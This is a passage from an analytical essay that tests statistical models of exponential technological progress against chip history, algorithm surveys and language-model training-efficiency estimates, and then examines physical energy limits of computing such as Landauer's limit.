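Suppose that the chance of drawing a cost below $x$ is proportional to $x^{\gamma}$ when $x$ is small. To beat a cluster that already costs little, all $d$ new costs have to be small at once. If the cluster costs $C$, the chance of this is proportional to $C^{\gamma d}$, and the saving from a success is proportional to $C$. So the total cost $c$ falls with the number of attempts $t$ as

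$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -Kc^{\gamma d + 1}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad c \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

after many attempts, where $K$ is a constant.

With $\gamma = 1$, halving the cost makes the next success twice as rare if the parts are independent, eight times as rare if each change affects three parts, and 32 times as rare if it affects five. The number of parts doesn't change the exponent, but a design with more parts takes longer to start following the power law.

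If quality is the inverse of cost, it grows just as it does with a Pareto tail whose $\alpha$ is $\gamma d$. For chip quality to double every two years, attempts would have to double every two years if $\gamma d$ is 1, and every eight months if it is 3. Research effort on chips doubled only about every ten years. If attempts grew no faster than effort, $\gamma d$ would have to be about 0.2. Since $d$ is at least 1, about a quarter of random proposals for a part would then have to cost less than a thousandth of the maximum, which is not believable.

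This model gives a power law, even though each attempt keeps most of the current design, because step 3 draws new costs from the same distribution however good the current parts are. Each part therefore goes through Muth's random search. If engineers instead multiply each current cost by a random factor, the chance of success no longer falls as the parts improve, and the same four steps give an exponential. McNerney and colleagues mention drawing relative to the current design as a possible extension, and note that intelligent designers should do better than random trials. Since changing this one step is enough to produce an exponential, the change needs its own evidence.

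Parts usually have different numbers of connections, which creates bottlenecks. Engineers can improve a part by changing it directly or by changing another part that affects it, and the easiest route is the one that disturbs the fewest parts. The part that improves most slowly is the one whose easiest route disturbs the most parts. Eventually it makes up nearly all of the remaining cost and determines how fast the whole design improves.

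The number of bottlenecks also affects how smooth progress is. In one simulated design with seven parts, one part was much harder to improve than the rest, and the design's cost fell in occasional large drops separated by long periods of no progress. In another design, four parts tied as the hardest, and the cost fell steadily because their separate drops averaged out. If this model describes chips at all, their smooth progress suggests that they have many bottlenecks of similar difficulty.

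Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested whether interactions slow progress. They chose six keywords that tend to signal interactions and counted them in patents from 27 technologies, whose performance grew between 3 and 65 percent a year. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the keyword count was 0.56 ($p = 0.002$), so the keyword count explains about a third of the variation in rates. The measure is crude, because a word such as "problem" can refer to an interaction between parts or to a machine that is too slow. The result supports the idea that chips improve quickly partly because designers can isolate the parts from one another, but it doesn't show why the improvement is exponential.

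### Fifty parts

Dividing a design into parts also helps explain why Moore's law is smooth. Searching a single pool of complete designs with growing effort gave a 170-fold jump about every fifteen years. Suppose instead that a chip's quality is the product of 50 independent parts, and engineers search for improvements to each part separately.

1. Attempts on each part grow at 6.8 percent a year, the rate that Bloom and colleagues report for research effort as a whole.
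2. Each part then sets 0.068 records a year.
3. Together the 50 parts set $50 \times 0.068 = 3.4$ records a year.
4. For $\ln Q$ to rise by 0.35 a year, each record has to add $0.35/3.4 = 0.10$, which is a gain of about 11 percent.

Splitting the effort among 50 parts doesn't slow the search for improvements to any one part, because the rate of new records depends on how fast the number of draws grows, not on how large it is.

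| Number of parts | Average time between gains | Average gain | Total improvement in each part, 1971–2014 | Tail exponent $\alpha$ of each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 years | 170-fold | 3-million-fold | 0.19 |
| 5 | 3 years | 2.8-fold | 20-fold | 1.0 |
| 50 | 3.5 months | 11% | 35% | 9.7 |

The tail also becomes much more believable. With 50 parts, a version of a part that is twice as good is about 800 times rarer.

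Five parts may be enough. They would produce about ten gains in the 29 years from Intel's first processor to the Pentium 4, and Intel's processors set at least ten records for transistor count in that time. None of the actual gains was tenfold or larger, and the chance of that in ten gains from the model is about one in three.

However, fifty parts that each improve by 35 percent make a chip 3 million times better only because their qualities multiply. If their costs add up, as they do in the model of McNerney and colleagues, improving every part by 35 percent improves the whole chip by 35 percent. Real chips have both kinds of part. The number of processors on a chip, the clock speed and the work done per clock cycle multiply, while the delays along a circuit path add up. Having fifty parts that all multiply and don't interact is a strong assumption, but having five is more plausible.

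Having many parts doesn't remove the need for growing effort, either. *Evolution and extinction dynamics in rugged fitness landscapes*, which applies the theory of records to biology, finds that $p$ independent groups produce on average $p \ln t$ records by time $t$. If engineers make a constant number of attempts on each of 50 parts, they get about $50/t$ gains in year $t$, or five in the tenth year and one in the fiftieth. If each gain is 11 percent, annual growth falls from 67 percent to 11 percent. More parts make growth smoother and faster, but it still slows over time.

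### Switching to new technologies

A constant supply of steps is especially hard to believe within one technology. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* simulates inventors combining ideas. A quarter of the combinations they try succeed, and the number of ideas at first grows about 12 percent a year. But if no combination can use the same basic idea twice, ten basic ideas allow only 1,023 combinations, and growth slows as these run out, producing an S-curve. Growth resumes when a new basic idea comes from science. In the slowest runs, which started with five basic ideas and rarely gained new ones, growth averaged about 4 percent a year, with long pauses.

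Clock speeds followed an S-curve of this kind. Personal computers ran at about 5 million cycles a second in 1981 and about 2 billion in 2000, an increase of 37 percent a year. Speeds then leveled off at around 3.5 billion because faster chips produced too much heat. Engineers kept raising performance by putting several processors on each chip instead.

Kurzweil explains the whole history of computing in this way. As *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) summarizes his view, each technology grows exponentially and then levels off, but its successors build on it, and the resulting "cascade of S-curves" gives exponential growth overall. Whether the overall growth is exponential depends on how the curves combine.

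Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, prove a theorem about one way of combining them. They multiply $k$ S-curves whose turning points are evenly spaced, $T$ apart:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - iT)}}.$$

On a log scale, each curve rises with a slope of about 1 until its turning point and is nearly flat afterwards. The growth rate of the product of ten curves therefore starts at 10, falls by about 1 at each turning point, and ends near zero. The product grows exponentially only before the first turning point, after which its growth slows and, without new technologies, eventually stops.

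The slowdown happens because all ten technologies are already growing at the start. For $\ln Q$ to rise in a straight line, each technology has to have no effect until someone invents it, then multiply quality by some factor $M$ before levelling off. If a new one arrives every $T$ years, $\ln Q$ rises on average by $(\ln M)/T$ a year. Kurzweil's chart shows about 14 orders of magnitude of improvement over the twentieth century, spread across five technologies from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Each would therefore have had to multiply quality by about 630, with a new one arriving every twenty years.

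Such a sum can be smooth. Suppose each technology's contribution to log quality follows a standard S-curve, and the middle 80 percent of the rise takes twenty years. Neighboring technologies then overlap so much that the growth rate stays within about 20 percent of its average. If the middle 80 percent takes only ten years, the growth rate swings between about a fifth and twice its average. Companies can smooth the curve further by developing a new technology in the laboratory and switching only when it overtakes the old one.

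Switching technologies can explain why progress continues after one technology runs out, and even why the line is fairly straight. But it needs the same assumption as the constant-step model, with far larger steps. Every couple of decades, somebody has to find a technology that improves performance by another factor of several hundred, and the S-curves don't explain why that would happen. None of this requires feedback, unless better computers make the next technology arrive sooner.

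It is also hard to confirm that the S-curves exist. According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), S-curves can describe performance data over short periods but not over the long term, where a random walk around an exponential, like Farmer and Lafond's, works better. A noisy straight line will always contain stretches that look like S-curves, so finding a few after the fact is weak evidence that they are real.

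### Kokotajlo's simulation

*Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)* (Kokotajlo, 2020) shows how easily a modeler can leave feedback in a model by accident. In the simulation, a civilization works on research projects, each of which is a list of tasks. Finishing a project makes new kinds of task possible and draws random speeds for some existing ones. The civilization adopts any speed that beats its current one, so later improvements to the same task are harder to find. The easy projects also run out first. But as tasks speed up, the civilization finishes its remaining projects faster, which is feedback.

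The number of finished projects usually grew exponentially or faster, and in some runs it followed a straight line on a log plot and then rose almost vertically. Kokotajlo expected much slower progress when he held research effort at 100 projects at a time, but he still got explosive growth. Holding effort fixed removed the feedback loop through research effort, but finished projects still sped up the research itself. That is feedback in the strict sense, so the result doesn't show that growth can explode without feedback.

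The growth pattern also depended on what was measured. The number of finished projects grew exponentially or faster, while the share of tasks that research had sped up rose unevenly but roughly linearly from 0 to 100 percent. Kokotajlo had made only a handful of runs, and he worried that the results depended on probability distributions he had chosen hastily. He never saw steady exponential growth followed by stagnation, but he hadn't looked hard for it. To test an explanation without feedback in such a program, a modeler would have to hold both effort and the speed of research tasks constant, so that finished projects improve the product but not the research.

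## Check the model against progress in algorithms

A distributional model has to explain progress in algorithms as well as in hardware. But the speedup from a new algorithm depends on the size of the problem and on the older algorithm it is compared with, so the same history can show rapid progress or none.

### Hold the hardware fixed

To separate algorithms from hardware, researchers run the old and new algorithms on the same machine, or count the steps that each one takes. The gain on a problem of size $n$ is

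$$\text{gain}(n) = \frac{\text{steps the old algorithm takes}}{\text{steps the new algorithm takes}}.$$

Suppose an old algorithm takes $n^2$ steps to process a list of $n$ items, and a new one takes $50\,n\log_2 n$. The factor of 50 is overhead, but the new algorithm's number of steps grows more slowly as the list gets longer.

| Items | Steps, old algorithm | Steps, new algorithm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
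| 100 | 10,000 | 33,000 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 500,000 | 2 |
| 1 million | $10^{12}$ | $10^9$ | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | $10^{18}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ | 670,000 |

The old algorithm is faster for lists shorter than about 440 items, where the two formulas cross. If computers improve and users move from lists of a thousand items to lists of a million, the new algorithm's gain over the old one rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1,000, although nobody has invented anything. Measured against the new algorithm, there has been no progress. Both measurements are correct, so a rate of algorithmic progress means little without a problem size and a baseline.

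Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the unit. Each doubling of a chess program's speed doubles the number of positions it can examine, but adds a roughly constant amount to its Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. Exponential growth in speed therefore produces roughly linear growth in Elo.

### Grace's six domains and the linear-programming figures

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* collected what anyone could easily measure in 2013:

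- Programs for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, improved 5 to 15 percent a year in competitions.
- Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs about one rank a year over three. Hardware accounted for roughly half of the progress in each game.
- The largest number that anyone had factored grew by 5.5 digits a year over two decades. Computing power rose ten-thousand-fold in that time, and Grace couldn't tell how much of the progress came from it.
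- Physics simulations owed about half of their improvement to hardware.
- Some programs for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimization in which some quantities must be whole numbers, doubled in speed every year on the same hardware.
- Machine learning showed steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy.

Grace estimated that algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware, the same range AI Impacts gives, and that progress was fairly smooth on a scale of years. But people had singled out the physics simulations and integer programs she included because they had improved so much. The satisfiability competitions, which set their tests in advance, show much slower progress than surveys that picked satisfiability problems afterwards. If the least selective evidence gives one of the slowest rates, the true average is probably lower than Grace's summary suggests.

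Hanson's other figures have the same weakness, because they also come from famous successes. He quoted an assessment that algorithms and hardware had contributed about equally over some 20 years to progress in linear programming, the optimization of a linear quantity under linear constraints. For sparse linear systems, which are large sets of equations with few variables in each, algorithms gained six orders of magnitude in 25 years (74 percent a year) and hardware gained four (45 percent a year). For simulations of many bodies attracting one another, algorithms gained ten orders of magnitude in 30 years (115 percent a year) and hardware gained seven (71 percent a year). In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) object that the White House report generalized from linear solvers alone to algorithms as a whole.

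### Sherry and Thompson's survey

To get a less selective sample, they went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and identified 113 algorithm families. A family is the set of algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced the worst-case number of steps on large problems, ignoring constant factors such as the 50 in the example above. They calculated yearly improvement rates for the 110 families where this was possible and compared those rates with a standard benchmark of processor speed from 1978 to 2017.

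| Problem size | Median improvement a year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median family overtakes hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion. Just under half of the families barely improved at any size, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. In that group, the first algorithm typically needed a number of steps that grew exponentially with problem size, but a later one needed a number that grew only as a power of problem size.

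Ignoring constant factors could have exaggerated the gains, because some algorithms, such as the fastest known methods for multiplying matrices, have so much overhead that nobody uses them. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing the full step counts for 65 percent of the families, and found nearly the same gains. A larger limitation is that they included only exact algorithms. Much practical progress comes from approximate methods, or from programs that do well on typical inputs but badly in the worst case.

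These results make Hanson's coincidence less striking. About three-fifths of the families belong to one of the two extreme groups, so algorithms have no typical rate of progress for hardware to match. Hardware's rate falls somewhere within a very wide range of algorithmic rates.

### Rare jumps within a family

Progress within a family looks nothing like Moore's law. One family in the survey finds the stretch of a list of numbers that has the largest sum. The first algorithm, in 1977, took $n^3$ steps. Later algorithms reduced this to $n^2$, then $n \log n$, and in 1982 to $n$. For a list of a million numbers, the three improvements cut the number of steps by factors of 1 million, 50,000 and 20, or twelve orders of magnitude in five years. There have been no improvements since, because reading the list takes $n$ steps.

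Improvements are much rarer in other algorithm families. On average, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps has had a 1.55 percent chance each year of being replaced by one that takes $n^2$, or about once in 65 years.

The number of improvements gives a rough test of random search. The average family contains eight algorithms, and if their qualities came in random order, we should expect $1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/8 = 1.7$ improvements after the first algorithm. The survey found 1.44, which is surprisingly close. But this is weak evidence, because researchers rarely publish algorithms that fail, so there were probably more than eight attempts, and the inventor of the eighth algorithm had usually studied the other seven.

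As for the spread, it is wide, lumpy and often bounded. Most algorithms for a problem fall into a few classes, such as $n^3$, $n^2$ and $n \log n$, with large gaps between them. The spread also widens as problems grow. If an algorithm takes $n^a$ steps, its quality is $n^{-a}$, so

$$\ln Q = -a \ln n.$$

The gap between two algorithms with different values of $a$ therefore grows in proportion to $\ln n$ on the log scale. The gap between $n^3$ and $n^2$ is three orders of magnitude at $n = 1{,}000$ and nine at a billion. Neither a fixed lognormal nor a fixed Pareto tail describes this growing gap well.

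A search over such a spread predicts a few large jumps and then nothing, which is roughly what happened in individual families. It doesn't predict the smooth curves that Grace found in whole programs. Part of the difference is that her data include constant-factor gains, which the survey leaves out. Programs also combine many algorithms. If a program relied on 50 algorithms that each took $n^3$ steps, one of them would jump to $n^2$ about every 15 months, and each jump would speed up only the part of the program that used that algorithm.

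### Training algorithms for language models

Language models learn by predicting text, and the compute for a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Researchers usually measure progress in training algorithms by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same prediction error. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from published results that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which looks like the result of fast and steady invention.

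In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind this progress. They trained a small model with 3.6 million adjustable numbers, swapping its modern components for older ones. A newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) improved compute efficiency by 17 percent, a newer way of encoding word order by 44 percent, and a change in where the model rescales its internal values by 87 percent. Together, all the innovations they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten.

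The gains didn't multiply either. When they reverted four components at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, while multiplying the separate effects predicted a 3.43-fold loss. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. At least for these components, this counts against models of successive improvement that treat a design as the product of independent parts.

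Most of the missing progress turned up when they varied the amount of compute. They compared the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. For each, they fitted the prediction error above an unavoidable minimum as a power of compute $C$:

$$\text{error}_{\text{LSTM}} = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad \text{error}_{\text{Transformer}} = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}.$$

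Setting the two errors equal gives the factor by which the LSTM needs more compute:

$$\text{gain} \approx 9.4 \times 10^{-6}\; C^{0.388},$$

where $C$ is now the Transformer's compute. The gain is about 6-fold at $10^{15}$ operations and 3,200-fold at $10^{22}$. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 2.4, with no new invention. This makes the switch to the Transformer a scale-dependent improvement, whereas a scale-independent one saves the same factor at any level of compute.

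The other large change whose benefit depends on scale was Chinchilla scaling, a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In the study's original version, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 91 percent of the total gain on a log scale, extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2025. A revised version gives 88 percent at 2023 levels of compute, with the Transformer contributing a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360.

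The choice of baseline can determine whether there is a trend. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a technique that activates only part of the model for each word. Their efficiency grows 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary Transformer, so relative to that baseline it grows 0 percent a year. The 63 percent follows from the formula above, because $C^{0.388}$ grows by about that much a year if compute grows 3.5-fold a year.

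These numbers are uncertain for two reasons. First, the experiments stopped at around $10^{18}$ operations, so the result for the largest models is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total of 3,360 could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even with the fit held to the measured error at $10^{16}$ operations. Second, the gain from mixture-of-experts may not be a constant twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one estimate of 7-fold at $10^{22}$ operations and another of 20-fold at $10^{20}$, both rising with compute. If either is right, progress relative to the ordinary Transformer isn't flat, but even more of it depends on scale.

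### Estimates from 2026

Later work has mostly widened the range of estimates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most $10^{19}$ operations, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better methods 3.7-fold. Together they raised it by 57 percent a year, or about 15-fold in six years, which is a third of the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would give. Patel and Han add that much of the work on methods made larger training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models can't measure.

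The table shows how much depends on what each estimate holds fixed.

| Estimate | What it measures | Growth in efficiency a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, from Gundlach and colleagues | Scale-independent changes only, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold |
| Patel and Han | Methods and data at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Forethought, from Gundlach and colleagues | Compute fixed at $10^{18}$ operations, 2017–2025 | 1.9-fold |
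| Gundlach and colleagues | Compute growing as it actually did, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, including data and later stages | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Least compute to match an earlier model's capability | 16- to 60-fold |

The row with the lowest growth comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, in which Tadepalli (2026) removed the scale-dependent changes from the original version's total. The 10-fold figure is a personal best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. A small model can reach a level with little compute by learning from a larger model's outputs, and the count usually leaves out the larger model's compute.

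Training costs give a rough check. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about \$43,000 in 2019 and \$73 seven years later, a 600-fold fall. It tentatively attributes 6-fold to cheaper hardware, 8-fold to better data, 5-fold to better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold to tuning programs to the hardware. If that breakdown is right, learning algorithms improved about 26 percent a year.

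Language models are also a rare case in which the spread itself can be measured. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold, while developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach the same capability. Models from a single developer varied considerably too. The 61-fold gap is extreme, but it suggests that methods in use differ by more than an order of magnitude, as a distributional model requires.

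### Hanson's hardware proposal

Hanson's favored explanation was that hardware drives progress in algorithms, which could happen in two ways. In the testing version, researchers have many decent ideas, but their computers are too slow to try most of them. In the overhead version, which he added a few days later, people already know better algorithms, but these help only on problems too large for current machines.

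He drew predictions from the testing version. Computers had stopped getting much faster at doing one step after another (serial computing), but were still getting better at doing many steps at once (parallel computing). Parallel algorithms should therefore keep improving at the old rate while progress in serial ones slows. Later, when limits on power use also slow parallel hardware, progress in algorithms should slow by a comparable amount. He inferred that governments should fund hardware research over algorithm research, since better hardware would lead to better algorithms anyway. He also inferred that self-improving algorithms were less likely to produce huge gains.

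The testing version explains progress in textbook algorithms poorly. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied. The share fell in later decades, even though computers kept getting faster. This makes sense, because someone can work out an algorithm's worst-case number of steps with pencil and paper. The overhead version does better. An improvement in nearest-neighbor search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, reduces the work by a factor of 15 with 100 items and about 4 million with 100 million items, so people with larger computers gain far more from the same idea.

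Training algorithms fit the testing version better. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review which found that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. For example, according to Forethought, the Chinchilla rule makes almost no difference at $10^{20}$ operations and roughly a tenfold difference in the largest runs, so researchers with small computers would have seen little effect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that finding the mistake the rule corrected took many expensive training runs, which helps explain why nobody corrected it until 2022.

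The Transformer is a weaker example. Its advantage is already sixfold at $10^{15}$ operations, and Gundlach and colleagues measured it in three days on eight chips. Faster hardware made the Transformer far more valuable, but researchers probably didn't need faster hardware to notice that the Transformer worked.

The prediction about serial and parallel computing is hard to judge. The algorithms that have improved most visibly since 2013 run on highly parallel chips, and the Transformer suits those chips better than the LSTM does. But the gains above are measured in operations instead of time, so they don't include that advantage, and the textbook survey deliberately excluded parallel methods.

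Nobody has yet seen what happens when all hardware stops improving. The nearest substitute is a calculation by Forethought, in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it did, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ operations. On a log scale, fixed compute removes half of the progress, which is a large effect but smaller than the comparable slowdown Hanson predicted. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, so that rate may not be sustainable.

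However, Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. This is evidence against the overhead version more than the testing version, because compute for experiments may still have grown.

A subtler objection from Cunningham and colleagues is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have them. If compute had stopped growing, they would have looked for methods that make better use of small training runs. The calculation with fixed compute would then understate what they could have achieved, since it includes only the algorithms they found while compute was growing. This is plausible, but the 26 percent a year in the GPT-2 comparison suggests that such methods haven't been easy to find, even for the many researchers who have only small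 computers.

### Algorithms that follow hardware

Both versions of Hanson's proposal can produce exponential growth in algorithms without a feedback loop. Let $H$ be the amount of computing available for a problem and $A$ the efficiency of the best algorithm against a fixed baseline. In the overhead version, a better exponent gives

$$A \propto H^b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d \ln A}{dt} = b\,\frac{d \ln H}{dt}.$$

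For the Transformer and the LSTM, $b$ is 0.388. In the testing version, the number of ideas that researchers can try each year is proportional to $H$. If the quality of ideas has a Pareto tail with exponent $\alpha$ and hardware grows exponentially, the quality of the best idea grows as $H^{1/\alpha}$, so $b = 1/\alpha$. Grace's range of 50 to 100 percent would correspond to a $b$ between 0.5 and 1, or an $\alpha$ between 1 and 2.

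This explains Hanson's coincidence better than assuming that two unrelated fields happen to have similar spreads, because growth in one field directly sets growth in the other. It does not explain the value of $b$, which the survey of algorithm families suggests varies greatly from problem to problem.

The two versions would look different if hardware stopped improving. In the overhead version, $A$ would stop growing at once. In the testing version, researchers would go on trying ideas at a constant rate, and the yearly percentage improvement would shrink. If hardware had been doubling every two years and $\alpha$ were 1, algorithms would have been improving 41 percent a year. After hardware stopped, they would improve 35 percent in the first year and about 8 percent in the tenth.

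Forethought describes a combination of the two, in which each level of compute unlocks a new pool of algorithms. In a distributional model, the spread then depends on $H$. Past progress is a poor guide to future progress in this case, because the next pool may be richer or poorer than the last. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports further changes to model design whose savings grow with compute, which is some sign that the next pool isn't empty.

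In all of these models, hardware influences algorithms, but not the reverse. A feedback loop would also require better algorithms to speed up the improvement of hardware, for example through better chip-design software.

Spending could also create a feedback loop, because the $H$ of a training run depends on spending as well as on the quality of chips. At the rates that Pilz and colleagues found for leading AI supercomputers, about 70 percent of the growth in computing power, on a log scale, came from higher spending. If people spent more because better algorithms made AI more useful, the growth of $A$ partly caused the growth of $H$, which is feedback in the wide sense. If they would have spent as much anyway, algorithms only followed hardware.

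## Set the physical and mathematical limits

A distributional model needs a ceiling on quality. Published estimates of how far hardware is from its ceiling run from about 2 orders of magnitude to 20, largely because people mean different things by a limit:

- A limit of physics holds for every machine of the stated kind, whoever builds it.
- A limit of a technology, such as today's silicon transistors, holds until engineers move to another one.
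- A limit of cost depends on prices, and can stop people from buying a better machine that physics allows.

Limits specific to one technology are the least durable. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite a prediction that the chip technology of 2005 would never exceed about 10 billion high-precision operations per joule. According to Sharma (2026) in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, the supercomputer El Capitan reached 59 billion in 2024. The prediction may have been right about the technology of 2005, but engineers have since replaced that technology.

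### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. The argument has four steps:

1. A memory cell that may hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible physical states.
2. Erasing the cell sets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy, which measures how many states it might be in, falls by $k \ln 2$. Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin.
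3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least $k \ln 2$.
4. At temperature $T$, this takes heat of at least

$$E = kT \ln 2.$$

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, $E$ is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. One joule can therefore erase at most $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits.

Ordinary arithmetic routinely erases bits. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and keeps only the 4. The inputs can't be recovered from the 4, because 1 and 3 have the same sum.

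Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so it is lower for a colder computer. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, studied a bit stored in the position of a vortex, a whirlpool of current in a superconducting film, at 4.2 kelvin. They used an alternating current to push the vortex back and forth between two resting places. In the best case, each cycle used about four times Landauer's limit for that temperature. Switching a bit isn't the same as erasing it, but in their simulations the energy needed to erase the bit was within a factor of ten of the limit.

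At 4.2 kelvin the limit is 71 times lower than at room temperature, but a refrigerator must pump out the heat. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to 300 kelvin. Including the original joule, the total is 71, which exactly cancels the gain. Real refrigerators need more work. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports that cooling considerably shrinks the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

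### Why real chips use far more energy

A modern logic gate dissipates between a thousand and a million times Landauer's limit each time it switches, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026). Ho and colleagues collected gate energies in a higher range, from 35,000 to 35 million times the limit. The gap has several causes, and engineers can't remove all of them.

One is reliability. A chip holds a bit with an energy barrier, and the chance that random heat knocks the bit over a barrier of height $E$ is roughly $e^{-E/kT}$ at each opportunity. If the barrier is only $kT \ln 2$, the chance is one half, so the memory is useless. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If each transistor has one opportunity to fail per cycle, keeping the whole chip below one error a year requires a barrier of about $64\,kT$, or 92 times Landauer's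 limit. An ordinary circuit loses that energy as heat when it switches. Ho and colleagues similarly allow a factor of 10 to 100 for reliability.

Another is the way circuits store charge. A cell of ordinary computer memory (DRAM) holds a 1 as charge on a capacitor, with energy $CV^2/2$, where $C$ is the capacitance and $V$ the voltage. To erase the cell, the circuit connects it to zero volts and the charge rushes out, turning all that energy into heat. Half the cells already hold a 0, so the average loss is $CV^2/4$. Chen and Limmer (2026) simulated a very small cell of this kind in *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*. At 0.08 volts, the formula gives a loss of about 32 times Landauer's limit. At 1 volt, which is closer to current practice, the same capacitor would lose about 5,800 times the limit.

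Landauer's limit also assumes that erasure is infinitely slow. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) explains that erasing in a finite time takes the cell out of equilibrium with its surroundings and releases extra heat. In simulations by Chen and Limmer, DRAM wasted the least energy when the voltage fell slowly enough for the capacitor to follow it. But static memory (SRAM), the faster kind on the processor itself, uses power just to hold its state, so erasing it too slowly also wastes energy. SRAM therefore wastes the least energy at an intermediate speed.

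Moving data uses the most energy. Ho and colleagues give about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is $10^{-15}$ joules) for a 16-bit arithmetic operation, 600 for sending a single bit across the chip, and 5,000 for fetching one bit from separate memory. Sending the bit across the chip takes about 200 million times Landauer's limit. Smaller transistors don't reduce this energy much, because the capacitance of a given length of wire has barely changed since 2007.

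### The ceiling for conventional chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu combined these costs to estimate the highest energy efficiency that conventional chips could reach. In their model, the energy per operation is

$$E = Q N + C L N V^2.$$

The first term is the energy $Q$ lost at each transistor switch times the number of switches $N$. The second is the energy needed to charge the wires, assuming that each switch charges one wire. Here $C$ is now the capacitance per unit of length, $L$ the average wire length, and $V$ the voltage. Leakage current turned out to be small enough to ignore.

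| Quantity | Range for an ideal conventional chip |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | $3 \times 10^{-20}$ to $10^{-18}$ joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimeter |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometers |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lower figure of 30 switches comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. Real chips use far more transistors per operation. The H100 has about 148,000 for every 16-bit operation it performs per cycle, compared with about 4,800 in a simple 16-bit multiplier. Many of the extra transistors are used for control circuits and other number formats. A more specialized chip could leave some of them out, but it would do fewer kinds of work.

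The energy needed to drive wires scales with the square of the voltage, so going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut it 49-fold. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but at that level the "on" current is only about four times the "off" current, and correcting the errors would probably use up the energy savings.

Ho and colleagues sampled values from these ranges uniformly on a log scale. Their central estimate was $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times the circuitry of a 4-bit one, so this corresponds to $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, so one standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

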